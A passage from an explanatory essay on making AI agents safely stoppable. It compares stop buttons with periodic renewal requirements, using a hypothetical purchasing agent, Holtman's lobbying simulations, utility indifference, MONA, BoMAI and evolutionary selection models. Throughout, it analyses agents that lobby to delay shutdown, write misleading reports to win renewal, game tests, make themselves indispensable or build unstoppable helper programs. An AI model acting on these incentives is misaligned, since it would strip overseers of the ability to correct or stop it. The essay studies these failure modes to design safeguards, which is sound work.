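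| Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent does best by building petrol cars before the button press and electric cars afterwards, so the button works as its designers intended. But each step of delay lets the agent earn 20 instead of 10, and it gives up only one petrol car to lobby. Holtman made the agent superintelligent in the narrow sense that it predicts the toy world perfectly and always finds the best plan. Holtman then varied its *lobbying power*, the number of time steps by which one lobbying action moves the press, and ran the factory for 25 steps each time.

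| Lobbying power | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never lobbied, and switched to electric cars after the press at step 6 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Lobbied once for a slightly later press |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Lobbied repeatedly, delaying the press further as its power increased |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | Lobbied for much of the run, delaying the press until the end or nearly the end |
| 1.5 | Lobbied often enough that the press never came |
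| 2.0 | Lobbied in every second step once the press was due, and the press never came |
| 5.0 | Lobbied in every fifth step once the press was due, and the press never came |

The pattern arises because each step brings the press one step closer, while lobbying with a power of 0.5 pushes it half a step away. Even an agent that lobbied at every step could delay the press only from step 6 to about step 12. Once the power reaches 1, lobbying pushes the press away at least as fast as time brings it closer.

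The strongest agent, with a power of 5, also gives up the least, losing one car in every 50 while it holds off the button press. The loss would be hard to notice from the factory's output alone, and the button would work if someone tested it. Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a second version of the factory, in which people replace the agent's goals through an input terminal instead of pressing a button. An agent with enough lobbying power again ensures that they never do, unless Holtman adds a safety layer that compensates it for the change.

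Holtman also tried to remove the incentive by adjusting the reward for electric cars built after the press. With lobbying power fixed at 0.6, the agent lobbied for a later press when this reward was 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, and for an earlier press when it was 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5. It did not lobby at 2.0, the only other value tested, where ten electric cars after the press earn as much as ten petrol cars before it. A value such as 1.9 should also work, because the agent would lose 2 by lobbying and gain only 1 from a step of delay. But the acceptable range is narrow, and Holtman points out that the designers would have to choose the value before starting the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them over that choice instead.

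By default, the factory in Holtman's simulation keeps building petrol cars until people act, so the agent gains by making them act later. Holtman suggests reading the button press as a new law that bans the sale of petrol cars. The renewal version, which Holtman did not simulate, would be a permit to sell petrol cars that expires after step 6 unless the legislature extends it. If each lobbying action gained as many extra steps as before, the agent's calculation would be unchanged, and it would give up as many cars to get extensions as it did to delay the ban.

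However, lobbying might well gain the agent fewer steps. The agent can delay a ban just by prolonging the legislature's deliberation, but if the legislature is still deliberating when a permit expires, the permit lapses. To keep the permit, the agent would need a decision in its favour, and if that is harder to get than a delay, the renewal requirement lowers its lobbying power. The simulation suggests that this would help most if the power fell below 1, where lobbying can no longer postpone the end of petrol production indefinitely. It would help little if the power fell from 5 to 2.

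### How continuation becomes the default again

All these advantages depend on the agent stopping when nobody decides to renew it. If lapses cause problems, people have their own reasons to prevent them. Suppose the furniture maker runs out of timber twice because the manager forgot to renew the agent. The company might then set the server to renew automatically unless the manager objects. It would still call this renewal, but the arrangement would work like a stop button. If the manager was 40 per cent likely to object, the agent could once again expect 90 orders from making the manager unreachable, compared with 60 from leaving the decision alone.

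Something similar has happened with website certificates, which vouch for a site's identity and expire after a fixed term. The industry cut the maximum term from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will cut it to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *SSL/TLS Certificate*, 2025). Davidson (2025) writes in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* that the 47-day term makes automation "essential". Automation suits certificates because software can check whether an applicant controls a website. But whether the purchasing agent should continue is a matter of judgement, which nobody exercises if a program renews it on schedule.

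Consent can also become meaningless without any automation. A train driver's deadman pedal is supposed to apply the brakes if the driver collapses. But the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found that the weight of the lower leg can sometimes hold the pedal at the right pressure even when the driver is unconscious. In January 2003, a passenger train overturned at about 117 kilometres an hour near Waterfall in New South Wales, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* concluded that the driver had very probably become incapacitated and that the deadman system had failed to intervene.

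The best evidence on how people approve AI agents' requests comes from software development, where coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests concern single actions rather than a further term of operation, but as with renewal, the agent does not proceed unless a person agrees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of such requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

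Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated alternative. But low stakes cannot easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

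Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to the incidents in 80 of them. In 31 of the reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision. For example, it might show a short command that ran a script, but not what the script did.

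Experience seems to move people towards automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rises above 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the same research, notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users still oversee the agent, but it now continues until they intervene instead of waiting for their permission.

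Being more careful in general may not prevent this. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 70 per cent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43 per cent among those who did not. These answers were self-reported and cannot show what caused the differences, but nothing in the results suggests that knowing about the risks leads to closer review.

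Approvals given in this way are also a poor basis for automating later ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If the furniture maker trained a program to copy the manager's decisions about renewing the purchasing agent, the program could also learn from the Fridays when the manager approved out of fatigue. Letting people set rules in advance has not solved the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 participants, who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues, the participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review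 to a model.

Renewal might work better than permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3 per cent of requests for single actions. Some of these rejections may only mean that the user wanted changes, but people evidently give more thought to larger, less frequent decisions, and a weekly renewal would be both larger and less frequent than a permission request.

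An automated reviewer can refuse requests as well as approve them. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an AI classifier the default reviewer of Claude Code's actions on several of its plans. In the experiment, this classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It receives the user's requests and the agent's attempted actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence its decision. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17 per cent. After repeated blocks, the system hands the decision to a human, or ends the session if no human is available. A company could handle renewals the same way, with the agent stopping if the automated reviewer is uncertain and nobody answers.

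Another approach is to make lapses less disruptive, so that people have less reason to prevent them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip without a current licence could still perform a basic set of safe operations. Similarly, the purchasing agent could keep recording deliveries after its term lapsed but place no new orders. Petrie suggests licences that last for several days, which would leave time to repair a broken connection. But a system could also keep running for those days after its overseer had lost contact with it.

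It would also help if approval took more than a click. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed that an AI should get human approval for every consequential action, from someone who understands the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits. The AI might have to teach the person the background, and perhaps set a quiz. Schulman expected a lot of pressure to abandon such a rule because it would slow work down. That pressure should be weaker for a renewal requirement, since the manager would face the quiz once a week instead of before every large order. But the purchasing agent would be teaching the manager while having an interest in whether the manager renews it.

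## Repeated decisions, short terms and agents that care only about the current term

When the manager renews the purchasing agent on a Friday, the agent gains another week and the chance of further grants on later Fridays. The earlier examples included only a single week's orders, so they understate what a grant is worth to an agent that cares about its whole run.

### What each renewal is worth

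Formal work on shutdown does not cover repeated renewal, but the standard method for valuing a stream of rewards does. Let r be the value the agent gets from one term, and q the chance that the manager renews it at the end of each term. The agent may count the next term for less than the present one, so let γ, its *discount factor*, be the fraction at which it counts the next term. If the agent gains nothing after it stops, its expected value V at the start of a term is

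V = r + γqV, so V = r / (1 − γq).

If we count orders in tens, a week of 100 orders gives r = 10. With γ = 0.95 and q = 0.9, V is about 69, or nearly seven weeks' orders. With q = 0.99, V is about 168. Raising the manager's chance of renewing by nine percentage points therefore more than doubles the value the agent can expect.

Suppose the agent could bring about that change by giving up an amount c in every term. With the new chance of renewal, q′, its value would be (r − c) / (1 − γq′). Setting this equal to r / (1 − γq) shows the most it would pay:

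c = γ(q′ − q)V.

Here that is 0.95 × 0.09 × 69, or about 5.9 of the 10 it earns. The agent would benefit from winning renewal even if that meant losing more than half its orders. With only one more week at stake, it would give up no more than 0.95 × 0.09 × 10, or about 0.9.

As with a single decision, the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown only if running is worth more to it than stopping. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, model shutdown as a state that an agent cannot leave. They describe earlier work on an agent that gets negative rewards until it shuts down and zero from then on, so it shuts down as soon as it can. In the renewal model, r = −10 would make V about −69, and the agent would give up as much as 5.9 in reward each term to lower its chance of renewal from 90 to 81 per cent.

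### What shorter terms change

Suppose a cautious manager reviews the agent every day of a five-day week instead of every Friday, so the agent earns 2 a day. If its weekly discount stays the same and its chance of passing all five reviews is still 90 per cent, V is about 65, hardly less than before. The agent would give up as much as 1.2 a day, or about 6 a week, to raise its weekly chance of passing to 99 per cent. Each decision still puts the agent's whole remaining future at stake, however short the term.

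If the manager were instead 90 per cent likely to renew at each daily review, the agent would expect to stop much sooner and V would fall to about 18. Although the agent would then have less to lose, it would give up a larger share of its work to keep running, up to 1.6 of the 2 it earns each day, if that raised the chance of renewal to 99 per cent.

Daily reviews also give the agent five times as many decisions to influence as weekly reviews do. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) treat a single shutdown decision as a snapshot of a longer process, in which any of the agent's earlier actions could have affected the overseer's choice. By the same reasoning, the agent can prepare for a Friday review in any earlier week. For example, it can gradually make itself indispensable, which Carey and Everitt identify as a way for even an obedient agent with a well-informed overseer to avoid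 shutdown. Short terms do not prevent this, because dependence on the agent builds up over many terms.

Short terms do reduce the time the agent spends unsupervised. Suppose a fault develops at a random moment and the manager has a 50% chance of noticing it at each review. The agent would run with the fault for an average of seven and a half working days under weekly reviews, and one and a half under daily reviews. The comparison holds only if the manager reviews as carefully every day as once a week, which is doubtful given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped rejecting dangerous commands.

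Frequent reviews also give the manager more recent information. Carey and Everitt call an overseer *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever the information they have should lead them to expect more harm from letting the agent continue than from stopping it. An overseer who knows more about what the agent will do can stop it less often and still be vigilant. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the constant supervision vigilance requires may be impractical.

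### Goals that end with the term

The manager chooses the term's length, but γ depends on the agent's goals. The less the agent cares about later terms, the less it would give up to be renewed.

| Discount factor (γ) | Value of running (V) when q = 0.9 | Most the agent would pay per term to raise q to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 69.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 |

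Thornley has proved a related result about patience and shutdown buttons. In the renewal model, the incentive to obtain renewal disappears at γ = 0, because an agent that cares only about the current term gains nothing from a grant. A renewal requirement would then remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, as it first seemed to, rather than shift it.

However, the goal has to end at a fixed time, not whenever the agent stops. An agent that wants to fill as many orders as possible by five o'clock on Friday gains nothing from a renewal, but one that wants to fill as many as possible "this term" would benefit from persuading the manager to extend the term to Sunday.

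In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent with a goal that ends in this way. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and types replies and rewards. BoMAI works in episodes and tries to maximise its reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

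Starting another episode is much like granting a renewal, and BoMAI has no reason to seek another episode. It also has no reason to seek power outside the room, because its messages can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, by which time that episode's rewards are fixed. But it does have a reason to discourage the operator from leaving early, because it would then lose the rewards for the remaining steps.

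Even with this arrangement, BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it might come to believe something false, such as that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds. It could then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later alter the memory. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's past experience would fit this belief as well as the true one.

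To rule out such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues penalise explanations that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that predicting the outside world as well as the room takes more memory than predicting the room alone. On that assumption, they prove that a severe enough penalty makes it as likely as desired that BoMAI will eventually stop planning around outside events. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as the human mentor it learns from. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version, repeats the warning that a sound arrangement works only if the agent also believes in it.

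These results are of limited practical use. They hold only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues can offer only informal arguments for the period before that. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. Even if it worked, it would have a reason to make its answers convincing, but a reason to make them correct only to the extent that the operator could tell the difference.

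### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a more practical approach at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA counts only the immediate reward, which amounts to setting γ to zero. To keep the agent useful over longer periods, an overseer adds a reward for actions they expect to help later. The purchasing agent could learn to negotiate a timber contract for the spring if the manager thought it was a good idea, but how the contract turned out would not affect its training.

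In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward when the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. When trained with MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

Another experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected the box going in, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one box before pushing both into the hole. The agent never did this when it looked only one step ahead, but did when its training accounted for enough later steps.

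Using Everitt and colleagues' test for control incentives, Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have one to control its current approval. They give the example of making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The manager who rates the purchasing agent's week may also decide whether to renew it. If so, an agent that misleads the manager to get a better rating could also be renewed as a result, even if it doesn't care about renewal.

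The overseer must also base its approval on the results it expects, not on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the outcome, the agent learned to exploit the copy. A manager who waited to see how the timber contract turned out before rating it would give the agent a reason to influence the later results. Yet past results are the most natural evidence for deciding whether to renew.

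An agent that cares only about the current term is also less useful. Suppose that negotiating an agreement with a new supplier would make the purchasing agent lose 5 orders this week but gain 2 extra orders in every later week that it runs. With γ = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the agent values those later gains at about 12 orders, so it would negotiate the agreement. With γ = 0 it gives them no value, and would negotiate the agreement only if the manager added a reward for it. Such an agent could also ruin the company's relationship with a supplier to fill one more order that week.

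The manager's approval can make up for this only when the manager recognises a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues point to AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players partly through a move that experts first thought was a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

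### Knowing what a trained agent cares about

Training an agent on short-term rewards does not guarantee short-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs. They say that MONA removes the incentive training gives an agent to pursue harmful multi-step plans, but that the agent might pursue them for other reasons, such as a "character" its developers gave it.

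If the agent's goal is known, mathematics can offer some assurance. Gunter and colleagues proved that if every nearly optimal agent in an environment shuts down within N steps on average, then agents even closer to optimal shut down within N + 1 steps on average in any sufficiently similar environment. They suggest that this could help show that an agent is safe if its known goal encourages shutdown, for instance by heavily discounting the future. The proof excludes agents that "play dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown but that they can leave. It also does not help a manager who is unsure what goal the agent learned in training.

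An agent's behaviour may not show whether it cares only about the current term. A purchasing agent that cares only about this week and one that hopes to run for years could both submit accurate records and wait for the manager's decision, if the second expects honesty to win it renewal. They might behave differently only when the second expects a refusal and sees a way to prevent it.

### Selection through renewal

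Even if every agent cared only about the current term, agents that are good at winning renewal could become more common, because developers may keep, copy or further train the agents that customers renew. The traits that helped those agents win renewal would then spread, even if no agent planned it.

Suppose 100 companies each use a purchasing agent with γ = 0. Ten of the agents happen to write flattering reports and have a 99 per cent chance of renewal each week, while the other ninety have a 90 per cent chance. If copies of the renewed agents replace the refused ones, the ratio of flattering agents to others grows by an average of 10 per cent a week. The flattering agents become the majority after 24 weeks and make up about 94 per cent of all agents after a year. If the reviews were daily, with the same chances at each review, they would become the majority within five weeks.

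*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a similar effect in an early experiment. Learning programs could choose to invest, which lost them half a point immediately but gained them a full point at the next step. The programs were set to value only the immediate reward (γ = 0), and those trained alone learned not to invest, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained many programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many of these programs learned to invest. A program that always invested scored 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that never did, so programs that invested were more likely to be copied. The effect was stronger with more frequent copying and with more programs.

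Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this by moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that one program's investment benefited the next program to arrive. A company could rotate its purchasing agents among managers, so that an agent would move on before it could benefit from a manager's goodwill. But the remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where copying the most accurate programs had led to larger changes in users' interests.

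More recent simulations suggest that much depends on the accuracy of the review. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gave each simulated model a set of beliefs, some of which scored well on a safety test but did harm in practice. Models with higher scores left more descendants. In one version, these deceptive beliefs were concentrated in a group that made up 10 per cent of the starting pool, yet about 32 per cent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive.

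Harsher refusals may not help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that make fewer copies of themselves if human evaluators judge that they are serving their own ends. A self-directed system accepts this risk. A compliant system gives up 10 per cent of its growth to behave well. A third type gives up 15 per cent to appear compliant, and a fourth gives up 20 per cent to evade human control. In the example below, the evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10 per cent of the time. Each figure is a type's growth as a fraction of the maximum.

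| Cut in copies after a bad evaluation | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears compliant | Evades control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30 per cent | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90 per cent | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that range, behaving well and being misjudged together reduce growth more than merely appearing compliant does. Lo and Zhao do not discuss renewal, but a refusal to renew that leaves an agent with no copies is like a penalty of 100 per cent. Compliant systems would then grow at 0.81, compared with 0.85 for those that only appear compliant. To reverse this, the evaluators would have to reduce their error rate below about 5.6 per cent, or make appearing compliant reduce growth by more than 19 per cent.

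Lo and Zhao show that selection can also favour helpful AI systems, if the systems depend on people to restore them after failures and people choose the helpful ones accurately enough. Accurate renewal decisions might have the same effect. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that because people select AI for its usefulness, it will tend to please its users rather than dominate them. This is some reassurance that AI won't seize power, but much less that renewal decisions will be sound, since an agent that pleases the manager is likely to be renewed whether or not it deserves it.

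Researchers disagree about how soon selection among AI systems could become dangerous. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions, in response to a critic who considers their warnings about evolving AI overstated. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support the distinction Müller and colleagues draw between settings where humans control which systems reproduce, as a breeder does, and open settings where nobody does. Renewal belongs to the first kind, so the developer can decide how much renewals count when choosing which agents to copy. It could, for example, audit agents' work after they have stopped instead of counting their renewals. But the audits would have to keep improving. In Eicher's simulations, deception fell significantly only when the tests adapted to the models and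 the evaluators became better at judging them.

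## Making the agent indifferent to whether it is renewed

An agent has no reason to influence the renewal decision if it expects the same value from stopping as from running. A fixed value for stopping won't match the value of running for long, so under *utility indifference* the agent adds a correction to the value of stopping and updates it based on what it could expect to achieve if it ran. Utility indifference makes the two values equal, whereas in a later proposal the agent has no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time.

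In Armstrong's example of the AI surrounded by explosives, the AI would gain nothing by seizing the detonator if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. But its makers would have to know how much it valued defection, and if they knew that, they would do better to make defection worthless to it. Armstrong's adjustment does not require this knowledge. It groups possible worlds that share a history up to the event that sets off the explosives. Within each group, it shifts the utility of the worlds where the event happens so that their average utility equals that of the other worlds. Armstrong proved that, before the event, an agent with the adjusted utility makes the same decisions no matter how likely the event is.

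The shift leaves the AI's other preferences unchanged, because adding a constant to a utility function does not affect which options score highest. Armstrong's proposal relies on this fact. An agent that prefers a tidy stop to an untidy one still does after the same number is added to the utility of both.

### The correction for a single renewal

Soares and colleagues built a similar correction into their three-step model of a stop button. The version for renewal puts a grant in place of an unpressed button. Let U_N be the agent's ordinary goal, such as the number of orders it fills, let U_S be a goal that rewards stopping properly, and let a be what the agent does before the decision. The agent's utility is U_N after a grant and U_S + f(a) after a refusal or a lapse, where

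f(a) = E[U_N | granted; a] − E[U_S | not granted; a].

E[U_N | granted; a] is what the agent expects to achieve on its ordinary goal if it does a and the manager then renews it. Adding this term compensates the agent for what it loses by stopping, and subtracting the other term cancels whatever it would have gained by stopping.

In the earlier example, the purchasing agent fills 100 orders if it runs next week and none if it stops. If it leaves the decision alone, f is 100, so it expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0 + 100) = 100. If it writes the misleading report, it loses 10 orders next week, so f falls to 90 and it expects 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 90.

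| What the agent does before Friday | Chance of a grant | Value without the correction | Value with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the decision alone | 60% | 60 | 100 |
| Writes the misleading report | 80% | 72 | 90 |
| Orders the wrong timber to provoke a refusal | 40% | 36 | 90 |

The chance of a grant no longer affects the result. Soares and colleagues prove this in general as Theorem 4. The agent prefers whichever action would better serve its ordinary goal if a grant were made, and it would not give up anything to change the chance of one. It still stops when told to, because f is a fixed number once the manager has decided (Theorem 3), so after a refusal the agent does whatever scores best on U_S.

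The result covers only interference that reduces what the agent can otherwise achieve. If the misleading report took no time from other work, both options would be worth 100 and the agent might do either. Holtman tested this with a simulated agent that built cars and could press or disable its own button. The agent did neither when interfering lowered that step's output by 1 per cent. When interfering didn't affect output, it was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone, and when interfering raised output by 1 per cent, it always interfered. Designers therefore have to make sure that interfering lowers the agent's output.

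### A correction for every renewal

An agent that the manager reviews every week needs more than one correction. In the earlier example of repeated renewal, the agent earned 10 a week with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 90 per cent chance of renewal, which made running worth about 69. If a refusal on any Friday is worth as much as a grant, the chance of renewal cancels out:

V = r + γ[qV + (1 − q)V] = r + γV, so V = r / (1 − γ) = 200.

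The indifferent agent values its future as though it would run forever, so each Friday's correction has to equal the value of that whole future. If the designers credited the agent with only the following week's 10 when renewal was refused, running would be worth about 76 and stopping 10, and the agent would again have a strong incentive to win renewal.

The right correction also depends on what has happened so far. Suppose that on Wednesday a customer will either place a large order, which makes next week worth 150, or cancel one, which makes it worth 50. On Monday the two are equally likely, so 100 is the right value for stopping. By Thursday, 100 is too low if the customer placed the order, so the agent wants renewal granted, and too high if the customer cancelled, so the agent wants it refused. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery. They add that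 an agent with many decisions needs a correction for every *partial history*, which is everything it has done and observed so far. Armstrong's grouping of worlds already works this way. An agent that cannot yet tell two histories apart can use their joint average and refine it later.

Renewal and refusal must also both remain possible. If the manager announces on Monday that there will be no renewal, the agent cannot calculate the value it would expect if renewed, because it would be averaging over worlds with zero probability. Armstrong foresaw this problem and recommended using an event with a fixed probability, such as a quantum measurement, but a manager's decision has no fixed probability. Holtman's simulated agent, which predicts button presses with certainty, had the same problem with the formula from Soares and colleagues. When the simulator replaced the missing value with zero, the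 agent went back to lobbying.

### What each safeguard changes

A renewal requirement changes which event ends the agent's operation, while indifference changes how the agent values that event. The purchasing agent's figures show that neither can replace the other.

| Safeguard | If the manager falls ill | Value of leaving the decision alone | Value of the misleading report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | The agent keeps running | 60 | 72 |
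| Renewal requirement | The agent stops on Friday | 60 | 72 |
| Stop button with indifference | The agent keeps running | 100 | 90 |
| Renewal requirement with indifference | The agent stops on Friday | 100 | 90 |

An indifferent agent with a stop button has no reason to resist a press, but it still runs until somebody presses the button. Designers can combine indifference with a renewal requirement, and Holtman briefly describes a control that effectively does so. People at a control centre periodically send the agent a signed message permitting it to keep using its ordinary goal. If the messages stop, the agent acts as if the stop button had been pressed. Holtman suggests this to make the control hard to disable, which indifference requires, but does not examine the other effects of having the agent stop by default.

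A drawback of the combination is that an indifferent agent lacks the ordinary agent's reason to want its manager at work on Friday. It would not give up even one order to remind a forgetful manager that a decision was due, so terms would lapse by accident more often, and companies would be more tempted to make renewal automatic.

### An agent that never expects to stop

Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that an indifferent agent behaves before the decision exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain the button will stay unpressed. In the renewal version, the agent acts as if the manager were sure to grant renewal.

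Suppose writing handover notes would lose the purchasing agent 2 orders next week, and U_S counts a stop without notes as a loss of 30. Without the correction, the agent writes the notes, because 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 0 = 58.8 is better than 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48. With the correction, writing the notes is worth 98 and skipping them is worth 100, so the agent never writes them. The loss of 30 no longer affects the choice because the correction grows by 30 to offset it.

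Holtman's simulated agent could predict exactly when people would press the button, yet in the last step before the press it stopped making cars so that it could improve a petrol assembly line it would never use.

Renewal makes this failure more frequent, since a term can end every week, but also easier to plan for, because everyone knows the date. The furniture maker could include the notes in the agent's ordinary goal, for example by deducting 20 orders from any week in which they were out of date. Skipping the notes would then be worth 80 orders and writing them 98. Holtman uses a penalty of this kind in a simulation where a fault was going to disable electric-car production after the press, and the agent could prevent it by building one fewer petrol car. The indifferent agent let the fault happen and then stood idle. When Holtman added a heavy penalty to the ordinary goal for being unable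 to perform well after a press, the agent built one fewer petrol car and prevented the fault.

### Letting the term lapse after bad luck

The indifferent agent judges an action by how well it expects to do if it is renewed. By arranging to be renewed only when it has been lucky, it can raise that expectation without improving its prospects.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses its stop button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 if there was no press, and the correction would make a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. They compare this to "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of a rival theory of rational choice,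 because the agent acts as if its commitment to press the button after tails made tails less likely.

An agent that needs renewal may not have to build anything. Suppose the purchasing agent has to apply for renewal, and the manager grants nine applications in ten. On Friday morning a supplier, equally likely to agree or refuse, will decide whether to sell the company some cheap oak. The agent values next week at 10 if the company gets the oak and at 0 if it doesn't. If the agent always applies, it expects 5 after a grant. On Thursday it could instead set its email to send the application only if the supplier agrees, and let its term lapse otherwise. Every grant would then come after the supplier had agreed, so the agent would expect 10 after a grant.

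This can do harm, because the purchasing agent would stop after ordinary bad luck, when the furniture maker most needs somebody to find timber. Still, an agent that stops too readily is not out of control. Thorstad even drops the requirement that agents should not cause shutdown requests, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage one.

The agent would also take reckless gambles. Suppose it could stake next week's 100 orders on a scheme that has a 1 per cent chance of producing 1,000 orders and otherwise produces none. The scheme would produce 10 orders on average. But if the agent let its term lapse whenever the scheme failed, it would value the scheme at 1,000 orders.

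The company could have the server ask the manager for a decision every Friday, whether or not the agent applied, so that the agent couldn't simply let its renewal lapse. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent without access to its own shutdown button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it. The purchasing agent could order a load of useless timber whenever it failed to get the oak. It may be safer to let this kind of agent decline renewal than to make it provoke a refusal.

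If the manager tended to withhold renewal after a lucky, unusually large deal in order to check it, most grants would follow ordinary weeks, and the agent would also have a reason to change that habit. The correction makes the agent indifferent to how often the manager refuses, but not to which weeks the refusals fall in.

The fault arises because the agent calculates its correction before the coin lands. Holtman has the agent calculate it when the button is pressed, once the result is known. After tails, the agent then gets the same low value whether or not the button is pressed. In Holtman's test, the agent could bet a step's production at double or nothing, and an arm pressed the button if the agent lost. Using the formula from Soares and colleagues, the agent took the bet at all the odds tested, even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. With the later correction, it ignored the arm and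 declined the bet unless its chance of winning was at least 50 per cent.

If the purchasing agent were indifferent to renewal, it would no longer gain by letting its term lapse after bad news, but it would also gain nothing by applying after good news. If applying took even a minute from its other work, the agent would let every term lapse. The server would therefore have to send the manager a renewal request automatically. This would be safer than it was before the agent became indifferent, because the agent could no longer gain from the manager's refusal.

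### Systems that outlast the agent's term

Soares and colleagues consider how the agent treats the systems it builds the hardest failure to repair. They imagine an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. By Theorem 6, the agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery halt when somebody presses the stop button, however much damage the machinery would otherwise do.

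Suppose the purchasing agent writes a helper program that watches prices and places orders. Making the helper stop whenever the agent stops would reduce the number of orders by 1, and a runaway helper has a value of −1,000 under U_S. If the agent leaves the helper unstoppable, a grant is worth 100. A refusal is worth −1,000 plus a correction of 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, which is also 100. A stoppable helper is worth 99 whether renewal is granted or refused, so the agent builds the unstoppable one.

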